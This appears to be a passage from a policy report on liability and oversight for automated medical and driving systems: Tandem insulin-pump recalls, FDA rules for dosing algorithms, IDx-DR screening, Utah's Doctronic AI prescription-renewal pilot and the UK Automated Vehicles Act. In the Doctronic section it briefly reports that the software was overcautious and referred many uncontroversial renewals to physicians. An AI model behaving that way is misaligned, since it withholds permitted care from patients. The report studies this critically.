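|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Software misjudges the glucose trend across a gap in sensor data | Too much or too little insulin | 85 Mobi pumps |
| August 2025 | Software defect when the pump is paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor | Unexpected correction dose | 122,958 units |
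| October 2025 | Pump wrongly detects a motor failure | Insulin stops | 4 serious injuries by 4 November 2025 |
| November 2026 | Pump wrongly detects a blockage | Insulin stops until the user responds | 1,248 serious injuries by 28 October 2026 |

FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) gives the cause of the first. When the sensor briefly lost contact, version 7.9 of the software filled in the missing period from the readings on either side. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, the software got the trend wrong. A pump that registers a fall as a rise adds insulin when it should hold back. The dose would then be wrong even if the sensor were accurate and the dosing formula sound. The FDA attributes the fault to a change in the software's design, so an update introduced it, as with Waymo's school-bus fault.

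Because the automation had a fault, Tandem phoned the affected customers and told them to switch it off and run the pump at the preset rate in their programmed profile.

No such fallback took over in the fault of November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), the pump sounds an alarm for a blockage that does not exist and suspends insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. Nobody had died by the end of October, but the FDA put the recall in its most serious class. Suspending insulin makes some sense when a blockage is real, because insulin that builds up behind it could arrive all at once when it clears, but after a false alarm it causes the shortage that the alarm is supposed to prevent. The design also depends on a quick response from a user who may be asleep, a kind of dependence that the FAA stopped accepting after the 737 MAX crashes.

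A similar fault in October 2025 stopped both insulin delivery and communication with the pump, MedTech Dive reported. It involved a motor that only makes the pump vibrate for alerts, according to the record copied in Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026). There is a case for stopping a pump that may be unable to alert its user, but doing so means that a false reading from a minor part cuts off a drug the user cannot live without.

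### Approving parts from different makers

A patient may use a sensor from one company, a pump from another and an algorithm from a third. The FDA approves each part under a device category, with conditions on what it may connect to. According to T1D Exchange, the Dexcom G6 was the first sensor cleared this way. Control-IQ later became the first dosing algorithm cleared this way, in a category the FDA calls interoperable automated glycemic controllers.

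Tandem applied to the FDA in July 2019. No category existed for its insulin-dosing algorithm, so it used a procedure called De Novo, in which the agency reviews a new kind of device and writes the rules for it. The FDA granted the request that December. Other companies can now use a shorter procedure, called 510(k), by showing that their algorithm is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and meets the same rules.

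FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) contains those rules. The algorithm may work only with glucose sensors and insulin pumps cleared for this use, unless the agency accepts an alternative. Its maker must specify how well the connected devices have to perform and show that treatment stays safe when communication fails. The system must also record every command and confirmation, as well as malfunctions, alarms, the user's responses and lost connections.

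The maker also needs a plan, agreed with the other manufacturers, for who handles complaints, reports injuries and investigates failures. Few arrangements for cars settle this so clearly in advance. The event record also helps investigators explain failures, and the FDA lists failure to find the root cause of a malfunction as a risk in its own right. In the Benavides case, by contrast, the plaintiffs needed a hacker to recover the crash data.

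The market is moving further in this direction. In November 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a Mobi pump for use with any compatible dosing algorithm. The FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) covers an algorithm from Medtronic that responds to predicted low glucose. Approval by category makes such combinations easier to sell, but it does not prove that each one works. According to *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*, the August 2025 defect appeared only with one type of sensor, so a test with a different sensor would have missed it.

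### Who answers for a wrong dose

Suppose the patient in the example enters 60 grams of carbohydrate for a meal that contains 30. If she needs 1 unit of insulin per 10 grams, she gets 3 units too many, enough to lower her glucose by 120 mg/dL. The limit on automatic corrections does not apply to this dose, and 6 units is ordinary for a meal. The system would have to suspend her background insulin for three hours to offset the extra 3 units.

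A user who misjudges a meal is the one hurt by the mistake, so there is little point in blaming her, and it is more useful to ask what the manufacturer owed her. People misjudge meals every day, and the FDA requires a study showing that intended users can operate the device safely. A manufacturer whose system turned these ordinary mistakes into emergencies could not fairly call them user error. If she accidentally typed an implausibly large number, such as 600, the pump should refuse it or ask again. If she deliberately entered meals she never ate to get more insulin, most of the responsibility would be hers.

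When a sensor from another maker fails, the event record should help show what each company must answer for. If the sensor sent believable but wrong numbers, its manufacturer has to explain why. If the numbers were impossible or stopped arriving, the maker of the algorithm has to answer, because its product must stay safe in both situations. It cannot claim that the risk was unforeseen, since the FDA warned in 2019 that lost communication between devices could lead to wrong doses, as MobiHealthNews reported. In the G7 case, the fault was in the pump's software, and Tandem issued the recall even though the problem occurred only with Dexcom's sensor.

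Some harm will remain that nobody could reasonably have prevented. A sensor can meet its accuracy standard and still be badly wrong one night, while the algorithm works as designed and the patient uses the system correctly. Such cases leave a small responsibility gap, though the companies still have to investigate and report what happened.

### Systems that patients build

Before any company sold an automated system, Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote an algorithm that linked an older pump to a sensor. They made it open-source in 2015, and thousands of people now use such systems, according to The Hospitalist. A user typically installs the software on a phone and connects it to a commercial pump and sensor.

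In a randomised trial of 97 people, an open-source system running on Android phones improved time in range by 14 percentage points compared with a sensor and pump that did not automate dosing, according to HCPLive's *Open-Source AID Systems Can Improve Glycemic Control in Both Children and Adults*. The improvement was slightly larger than in the Control-IQ trial, but the trials enrolled different people, so comparing these figures does not show which system is better.

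Home-built systems are more transparent than commercial ones in that anyone can read their code and the public list of reported faults, whereas many commercial algorithms are trade secrets, as Lal and colleagues observe. But accountability is much weaker for home-built systems. Most have no regulatory clearance or dedicated support line, and users rely on volunteers in online forums. If a volunteer finds a dangerous error, the correction can be public within hours, but no manufacturer has a duty to find every user and warn them.

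An adult who understands this and chooses the system anyway takes on much of the responsibility that a manufacturer would otherwise carry. That seems fair when the risk is her own, but less so when a parent builds a system for a child. The volunteers who publish dosing code also bear some responsibility. They know that strangers will depend on it, and they should not hide a known fault. A doctor who supports a patient's choice has a smaller role, mainly to explain the risks and help with the settings. Lal and colleagues write that many clinicians lack the training to help with the settings.

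One algorithm from this community has since become a regulated product. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop under its rules for interoperable parts.

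## Eye screening and prescription renewal without a doctor

A system that screens a patient's eyes or renews a prescription decides once, and nobody may check on the patient again for months. An insulin pump, by contrast, gets a new glucose reading about every five minutes and can adjust its next dose. In the United States, one eye-screening system had to pass a trial before clinics could use it. Utah let another company, Doctronic, start renewing prescriptions under the supervision of doctors, who would withdraw in stages.

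### A narrow question with a pass mark

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina long before a patient notices a loss of sight. Regular eye examinations catch the damage early, but many patients miss them. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device that could give a screening result for this condition without a clinician interpreting the images. A clinic employee photographs both eyes, and the software checks the images for more than mild diabetic retinopathy. Patients who test positive get a referral to an eye specialist, and the others return for another screening in 12 months. The FDA excluded pregnant women, people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, and anyone who had already had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye.

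Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care clinics, where staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures. Specialists at an independent centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. The researchers had locked the software and set the pass marks before the trial began.

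| Measure | Meaning | Pass mark | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the condition whom the software detects | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without it whom the software clears | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have the condition. At these rates the software would detect 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer 84 patients without the condition, so about half of all referrals would be unnecessary. That is reasonable for a screening test, because an unnecessary referral leads only to an eye examination that the patient should have had anyway. The 13 missed patients are worse off, although they can be screened again a year later. The trial compared the software with expert graders and did not measure whether patients kept their sight.

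The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepted liability for errors its software makes when clinics use it as directed, and it carries malpractice insurance. This seems fair, since a family doctor who cannot read retinal photographs has no way to check the result. The American Medical Association said in 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for misdiagnoses. The company can afford to do so because it answers for only one yes-or-no result, while the clinic remains responsible for arranging the referral.

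Digital Diagnostics now sells the system as LumineticsCore, and at least two competitors have FDA clearance for similar products. Clinics have been slow to adopt them. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found 15,097 claims for this kind of screening up to June 2023. The database did not cover every patient, but the number is very small for a country where tens of millions of people have diabetes.

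### A temporary exemption from the rules

Doctronic instead used a regulatory sandbox, an arrangement in which a government suspends certain rules for one company, for a limited time and under supervision, so that it can test a product the rules would otherwise block. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy for this purpose in 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot grant an exemption without the agency that regulates the profession, and its main aim is to gather evidence on whether a rule should change. The Utah Department of Commerce noted in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that Arizona and Texas have also created AI sandboxes.

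Utah chose renewals as an early test because they take up doctors' time and carry fairly low clinical risk, according to Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI*. Patients who cannot get a renewal may also stop taking a drug they need. Officials and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025, and the company began renewing prescriptions that December, The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported. Patients pay $4.

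A state can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic therefore did not have to pass a trial like the one for IDx-DR.

The company's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. Its system and a human clinician gave the same leading diagnosis in 81 percent of them, and their treatment plans agreed in 99.2 percent. The results are encouraging, but Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study. The study also tested a different task, since diagnosing a new complaint requires different information from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug she has taken for years.

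### How a renewal works

The full procedure is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed text despite the word "Draft" in its title. In an invented example, a patient has taken apixaban, a blood thinner, for two years to prevent a stroke.

1. She opens an account and proves her identity through an outside verification service. This also stops people from collecting extra supplies under several accounts.
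2. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and checks that the name is hers.
3. Doctronic looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions. If her doctor has changed the dose, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah.
4. The software asks what dose she takes and why, whether the drug is working, and whether she has side effects, allergies or new symptoms. It also asks about her other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that the drug requires.
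5. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines. It then sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

The software may not start a new drug or change a dose. It must refer a case if the information conflicts, the case is too complex or the patient's condition suggests the drug may be causing harm. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can also refer the renewal to one of Doctronic's physicians.

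The second step has a weaker fallback. If the software cannot read the label or match the name, it declines the request and gives the patient an email address for technical support. The agreement does not require a referral to a physician at that point. Declining is safe for someone renewing vitamin E, but a patient who runs out of a blood thinner has a higher risk of stroke.

The fourth step depends heavily on what the patient knows. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the state's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. The patient in the example may have an undiagnosed ulcer. A careful question about dark stools or tiredness could reveal it, and a hurried doctor might not ask. But a doctor with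 her blood count could notice a slow bleed that she had not.

### The list of drugs

The agreement listed 192 drugs in nine classes, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and eye drops, and excluded controlled substances. The state has since removed two drugs, leaving 190, which explains why published counts differ. One was flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. The other was a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence, which made it a poor fit for a programme meant to focus on drugs with low potential for abuse.

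Other entries on the list also warrant review. Ketorolac, for example, is a painkiller whose tablets carry a US warning against use for more than five days, yet the shortest renewal lasts 30 days. A system that followed the guidelines should refuse to renew it, and the agreement limits the number of renewals for each drug. Leaving ketorolac off the list would still be safer, because that protection works even when the software makes a mistake.

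Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that most of the drugs are low-risk. That is true, but it does not make the other drugs safer for the patients who take them.

### Withdrawing the doctors in stages

The agreement reduces human review in three phases.

| Phase | Cases | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
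| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10 percent of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases passed to physicians |

Dinsmore's later *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the first phase as covering 250 renewals for each class of drug, rather than 250 patients. Both versions are right for their time, because the state changed the rule. According to the state's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot would originally have moved to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of drugs now advances separately after 250 of its own. The state must also approve each move.

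The change was an improvement because, under the original rule, physicians could have reviewed 250 renewals, mostly for allergy tablets and blood pressure drugs, and then stopped checking blood thinners in advance after seeing hardly any. If the groups match the nine classes on the list, physicians must now review at least 2,250 renewals in advance before they can stop doing so for every group.

Even so, 250 cases are few. If physicians find no dangerous renewals among them, the formula used earlier for Waymo and school buses gives an upper limit of about 1.2 percent on the share that are dangerous, with 95 percent confidence. After another 1,000 clean cases, the limit falls to about 0.24 percent. Physicians review those 1,000 after the pharmacy has the prescription, so the patient may already be taking the drug by the time a physician finds an error.

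The monthly samples are much weaker at detecting rare errors. Suppose Doctronic renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and two of them are dangerous. A 5 percent sample would include at least one of them in only about one month in ten, and a 10 percent sample in about one month in five. Random samples can show that the system has become worse overall. To find rare errors, reviewers would do better to focus on the riskiest drugs and on patients with several illnesses.

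The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often the software approves requests and how often physicians agree with it, but it does not say what rates are good enough. For IDx-DR, the threshold for failure was known before the trial. In Utah, officials who want the pilot to succeed could see the figures before deciding what counts as good enough.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Normally a doctor who renews a prescription carelessly can lose her licence. The agreement changes this in several ways:

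| Subject | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Doctronic's software | The state's licensing division will not take action over its renewals as unlicensed practice |
| The physician named on the prescription | The division will not enforce rules on unlawful or unprofessional conduct, if the physician relied on the software, did nothing except serve as the named prescriber, and had no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider |
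| Medical records | Doctronic does not have to create a medical record, keep it and make it available to the patient, as telehealth providers normally must |
| Injured patients | They keep every legal remedy against Doctronic |
| The software's decisions | Doctronic must log every decision point and make the log available for review |

There is a good argument for protecting the named physician, since someone who never sees a case cannot prevent a mistake in it, and punishing her would make her a moral crumple zone. But then it is unclear why her name is on the prescription. A pharmacist or patient will probably take it as a sign that a doctor considered the case. The condition about contact also creates a bad incentive. If the physician phones a patient because something looks wrong, the ordinary rules apply to her again, so a cautious physician might prefer not to call.

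The state describes these arrangements more favourably than the agreement supports. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* tells patients that a licensed clinician is still responsible for their care and that clinician licensing standards are "untouched". The standards still exist, but the division has promised not to enforce many of them against the physician whose name is on the prescription.

Under the rule on records, a decision log can help an investigator reconstruct what the software did, evidence the plaintiffs in the Benavides case lacked at first. But the patient's own doctor may still not know that the drug was renewed or what the patient said about her symptoms. Nothing in the agreement gives patients a right to see the log.

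In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues argued in "When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription" that automated renewal spreads responsibility across the developer, a contracted physician, the state, the pharmacy and the patient. They also found that Doctronic's terms of service capped damages, required individual arbitration and denied that any physician–patient relationship existed. A malpractice claim usually depends on such a relationship. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises their article, which appeared in August.

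The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and the company says it has malpractice insurance that covers AI. But even a patient with a right to compensation may find that arbitration and a cap on damages make a claim hardly worth pursuing.

To address this, the state now says that participating companies must carry insurance or insure themselves, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms. The agreement signed in October 2025 contains neither rule, so officials either added them for Doctronic later or wrote them only into newer agreements. Mello says courts have not yet settled who is liable for such errors, mostly because nobody has brought them a case.

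### Nine months of results

The first figures came from Doctronic's own reports. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where physicians and the software disagreed, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate. Outside security testers found weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but the state judged that the safeguards greatly limited the danger to ordinary users. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

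In the first detailed data, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician, according to TechTarget. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, thought it had been too cautious and often referred uncontroversial cases. Such caution does little harm while a physician reviews every case anyway. It would matter more if the company came under pressure to save physicians' time, because the easiest way to save time is to refer fewer cases.

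The most complete figures come from the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, which obtained Doctronic's data from the state. The public radio station KUER published its findings on 22 October 2026, and Nonalgorithmic reports the main numbers:

| Figure | Source |
|---|---|
| 2,317 renewal requests from January to September 2026 | Doctronic's data |
| Fewer than 600 completed by the AI | Doctronic's data |
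| 13 reviewed renewals flagged for safety concerns, with both reviewing physicians disagreeing with the AI | Doctronic's data |
| 97 percent agreement with human doctors, and no adverse events | Doctronic's public claim |

The AI thus completed at most about a quarter of the requests, far below the 72 percent in the first data. The two figures probably measure different things, because a renewal that the AI recommends and a physician approves may not count as completed by the AI. Patients may also have abandoned some requests or failed the identity check. Either way, the software has so far saved doctors less work than the early percentage suggested.

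Physicians flagged 13 renewals, which is about 2 percent if they reviewed about 600 and about 0.6 percent if they reviewed all 2,317 requests. A flag does not mean that a patient was harmed. Neither rate would be alarming while a physician can still stop the renewal, but 2 percent would be far too high for a system working alone.

The claimed 97 percent agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If a careful doctor would refuse 30 of 1,000 requests, a program that approved everything would agree with the doctor in 970 cases, or 97 percent, and would miss every dangerous one. Doctronic's software clearly does not approve everything, but the agreement rate does not show how many of the 30 it would catch. The IDx-DR trial measured sensitivity, the share of such cases caught, separately for this reason. Agreement could also be too high if reviewers see the software's recommendation before they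 decide, since clinicians often accept a model's wrong advice.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the medical board, offers a better comparison. It reports that physicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that many of the disagreements concern cases on which doctors differ anyway, but it does not show how the software performs on the few requests that nearly all doctors would refuse.

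"No adverse events" is also weak evidence, because the agreement requires the company to report only harm "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who starts bleeding will go to a hospital, and the hospital has no particular reason to tell Doctronic. The state could look for such cases by comparing the company's records with hospital admissions.

Moreover, physicians probably approved most of these renewals before the pharmacy received them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that after about three months the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician had to authorise every request. Some drugs may have left that phase since then, but if only renewals completed by the AI count towards the 250, at most two groups can have reached that number by the end of September. The results are therefore some evidence about software and a doctor working together,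 but probably very little evidence about what happens without the doctor.

The state has begun using ten volunteer clinicians to check Doctronic's figures, according to Nonalgorithmic. This is clearly better than relying on Doctronic's own physicians, but volunteers may lack the time or authority an official auditor would have.

### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter to the state's AI office that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* (Cabrera, 2026) reported that they wanted the state to suspend the pilot. It was strange to leave the board out, because Doctronic's proposal had promised to share its results with the board.

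The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials thanked the members for their clinical expertise and said they would try to address the concerns, but they did not suspend the pilot. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office to discuss proposals.

Suspension was hard to justify on immediate safety grounds, because a physician still had to approve every renewal. The board had a much stronger case for refusing to let the pilot enter its second phase until Doctronic had access to the information needed for a safe renewal. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 doctors and medical students, took a similar position in June when it asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

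Access to patients' records is the most important of these safeguards. Jaiswal and colleagues found no evidence in the public documents that the software had access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. Some drugs on the list, including levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, are safe only with regular blood tests. A patient can truthfully answer that she had her blood test last month without knowing that the result was bad.

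The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. It sets out the advantages of access and then compares them with the information that American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because it would be unreasonable to require of software what is not required of every doctor. Doctors often renew a drug without speaking to the patient, and a telehealth doctor may never have seen her record.

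But the comparison favours the state only for some drugs. Renewing an allergy tablet without looking at the record carries very little risk, whereas a doctor who renews a heart-failure drug without checking kidney function is practising badly, however common that may be. The sensible rule would be to require recent test results only for drugs that need monitoring. The slides for the medical board list "improved" requirements on health records among the changes to the pilot, but give no details.

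### Whether a sandbox is the right place to learn

Supporters of the pilot can point out that requiring a human prescriber produces no evidence about whether a machine would do as well, and that patients in rural Utah already go without care. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, describes the safeguards as "meaningful" and notes that the pilot responds to shortages of doctors and the cost of seeing one.

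Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania disagrees. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in its subtitle. He told the Associated Press that the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. The analogy shows what is missing. A new doctor has to pass examinations with a fixed standard and spend years under supervision, and a licensing board can discipline her afterwards. Doctronic was supervised, but it was not examined on the task itself, and the state gave up part of its power to discipline.

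A sandbox can still produce good evidence if it is run like a trial, with a pass mark and an independent check on the results. Utah's AI office must manage a conflict, since its legal mandate is both to protect the public and to foster innovation. But the agreement lets the office end the pilot at any time and for any reason, even without proof of harm.

### The expansion of October 2026

Utah announced several new health pilots on 5 October 2026, along with outside evaluators, according to Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Mello had warned that approval of one system tends to lead quickly to much wider use. The programme now covers these companies:

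| Company | What its system does |
|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews drugs for chronic conditions |
| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric drugs |
| August AI | Renews existing prescriptions |
| Nolla Health | Diagnoses mild acne and prescribes treatments for the skin |
| Expect Fitness | Assesses patients and provides physical therapy exercises, including after childbirth |

Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had also signed on. Doctronic's first term was due to end that month, and the state could extend it. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November.

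The acne pilot goes further than the renewals because no doctor has chosen the drug beforehand. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes it as the first path in any state for an AI system to issue initial prescriptions. Its rules are stricter than Doctronic's were at the start. For now, two physicians must independently approve each prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. To move to weekly review, the system's decisions must match physicians' in at least 95 percent of cases, and it must never have missed a "hard stop", a condition that forbids it from prescribing, such as pregnancy, severe acne or age under 18.

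The second requirement avoids the problem with Doctronic's 97 percent figure. A program that approved everything might reach 95 percent agreement, but it would fail this requirement by approving a pregnant patient. The hard stops also work like runtime monitors in aircraft, using simple rules to limit the system whatever its more complex parts recommend. But they depend on honest and accurate answers, and a patient may not yet know that she is pregnant.

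After a severe adverse event, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours and return to full review by physicians. This works only if enough doctors are available that day, which may be difficult for a company that has built its service around not employing them. The state should therefore test the return to human review before it lets the company operate without doctors.

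## Laws that decide in advance who answers

Utah suspended its licensing rules for one company and left much of the liability question for later. Britain and the European Union have passed general laws that settle parts of that question before anyone is hurt. The United States relies mostly on older rules, under which carmakers certify their own vehicles and courts divide the blame after a crash.

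### Three roles in British law

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle to drive itself in stated places and conditions. The vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally without anyone watching the road in case they need to intervene. Driver assistance such as Autopilot cannot qualify, so the Act would not protect a driver in George McGee's position.

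| Role | Who has it | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | A company named for each authorised vehicle | Make sure the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally |
| Licensed operator | A company that oversees journeys with no one in charge on board | Detect and respond to problems during the journey |
| User-in-charge | A person on board who could drive but is not driving while the system is on | Take over on request, and meet a driver's other duties |

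The self-driving entity may be the manufacturer, as Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the same company may also be the operator. The entity must have a good reputation and sound finances, which should keep out shell companies that could not pay a fine. A public register will name the entity for each authorised vehicle.

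A traffic offence normally requires a driver who committed it. Under the Act, however, a vehicle itself "commits a traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, had a person been in control. The regulator can then order the self-driving entity to correct the behaviour, compensate the people affected or pay a fine.

The regulator can also suspend the authorisation or change its conditions after a single infraction. In Austin, the school district could only ask Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, whereas a British regulator could remove those hours from the authorisation. It might hesitate after one violation, but it would have little excuse for not acting after a series like Austin's.

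### One crash, before and after a handover request

Suppose a woman is reading in an authorised car on a motorway. Heavy rain begins, and the car signals her to take over within ten seconds. The Act calls this a transition demand and leaves the length of the period to regulators. The car then hits a motorcyclist. Whether she can be prosecuted for the way it was driving depends on when the crash happened.

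| Moment of the collision | Is she immune? |
|---|---|
| Before any request | Yes |
| Six seconds after the request, while the car is still driving | Yes |
| One second after she takes over, because of something the car did earlier | Yes, unless her own driving also fell below a careful and competent standard |
| Fifteen seconds after the request, while she is still reading | No |
| Fifteen seconds after the request, because the car failed to cope safely with her not responding | Yes |

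The self-driving entity can still face sanctions when she is immune. If she loses immunity, prosecutors would still have to show that her own conduct, reading after the deadline, amounted to an offence.

The motorcyclist can claim from the car's insurer in every row of the table. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must pay when an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, and the victim does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This closes much of the liability gap that opens when software replaces an employed driver.

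At 70 mph, the car covers about 310 metres in ten seconds. It must drive safely for that whole distance, warn her again at the end and cope if she does nothing. A manufacturer therefore cannot use the request as a last-moment alarm like the one in Uber's car in Tempe.

The immunity covers only how the car is driven, so she can still be prosecuted for being drunk. It does not cover unpaid tolls or a car she has left badly parked, and she loses the immunity if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to.

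To claim immunity, the accused has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the ten seconds had not run out, and finding the evidence may be her greatest difficulty. The proof is in the car's log, which is held by a company that may prefer her to be at fault. The log may also have to be precise enough to show very small differences in time, since Autopilot shut off just before McGee's crash. The Act lets ministers require companies to share data with authorities and insurers. The immunity's success will depend heavily on whether those rules also get the data to the accused.

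### The careful and competent driver

The Act requires a set of safety principles that aim for better road safety overall and for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on the draft, points out that this standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. In an earlier consultation, 56 percent of respondents supported the standard and 39 percent opposed it. Some wanted a more ambitious one.

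The draft describes behaviour and does not set a crash rate. It covers controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users and adapting to conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, in which the benchmark is a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

Testing behaviour avoids having to drive hundreds of millions of miles to measure a death rate. But the government is wrong to infer that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. Waymo's cars could probably have passed most tests of good driving while a software release was making them drive past stopped school buses. The standard also does not settle the hardest cases, such as how fast to drive past a parked van that might hide a child.

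The same phrase appears in a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, which would give countries a common basis for approving vehicles. The regulation would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, monitor their vehicles in use, and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. In June 2026 the British government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. Uber's test division had no safety department, and such a safety case would have exposed this.

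### Duties of candour

Under the British Act, a company commits an offence if it gives the regulator false or misleading information, or withholds information it must provide, when this would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely its vehicles will travel. An individual convicted can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if someone then dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that accurate, complete information would have shown to be a risk.

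Companies may have to nominate a person, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information. If the company is guilty, so is the nominee, unless the nominee took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who agreed to the deception is also guilty. At Cruise, a paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the report that left it out. Under the British rules, ignorance alone would not excuse a nominee, who would have to show that they had tried to find out what the engineers knew.

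The regulator can also require a company to make staff available for interview, including people whose only connection to Britain is their work for the company. This could matter if a remote assistant abroad gives a car a wrong answer, although the company only has to take reasonable steps to make that person available.

Separate inspectors will look for the causes of incidents without assigning blame, as the NTSB does in the United States. They can demand data, search premises and investigate anything that had the potential to cause damage. They could therefore investigate a near miss at a school crossing, whereas the US crash-reporting order does not cover near misses. Their reports may include facts from which a reader could infer who was at fault.

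Much of this candour is owed to officials. Anyone who receives information under the regulator's powers commits an offence by passing it on without authority, and ministers have yet to write the rules on publishing inspectors' reports. Outsiders such as Koopman could criticise Cruise's design only because the investigations were public. If the British rules turn out to be restrictive, the public may learn very little of what the regulator knows.

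### What is in force in late 2026

Most of the Act is not yet operating. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until the safety principles take effect, so nobody in Britain yet has a user-in-charge's immunity under it. Simon Lightwood, a transport minister, told Parliament that the principles would come before it in 2027 (Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). CMS expects full implementation in the second half of that year (*UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

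The part of the Act covering permits for driverless passenger services came first, taking effect on 15 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). But when Uber and the British company Wayve began paid rides in London on 3 September, they used the ordinary minicab licence. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that this licence requires a driver who stays ready to intervene and is legally responsible throughout, even while the software drives. At the launch, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the driverless permit. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported that the cars still carried drivers on 1 November.

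These drivers have the job that Rafaela Vasquez had in Tempe, watching a machine that seldom fails. The Act would eventually free people from that job, but for now the law holds the driver responsible.

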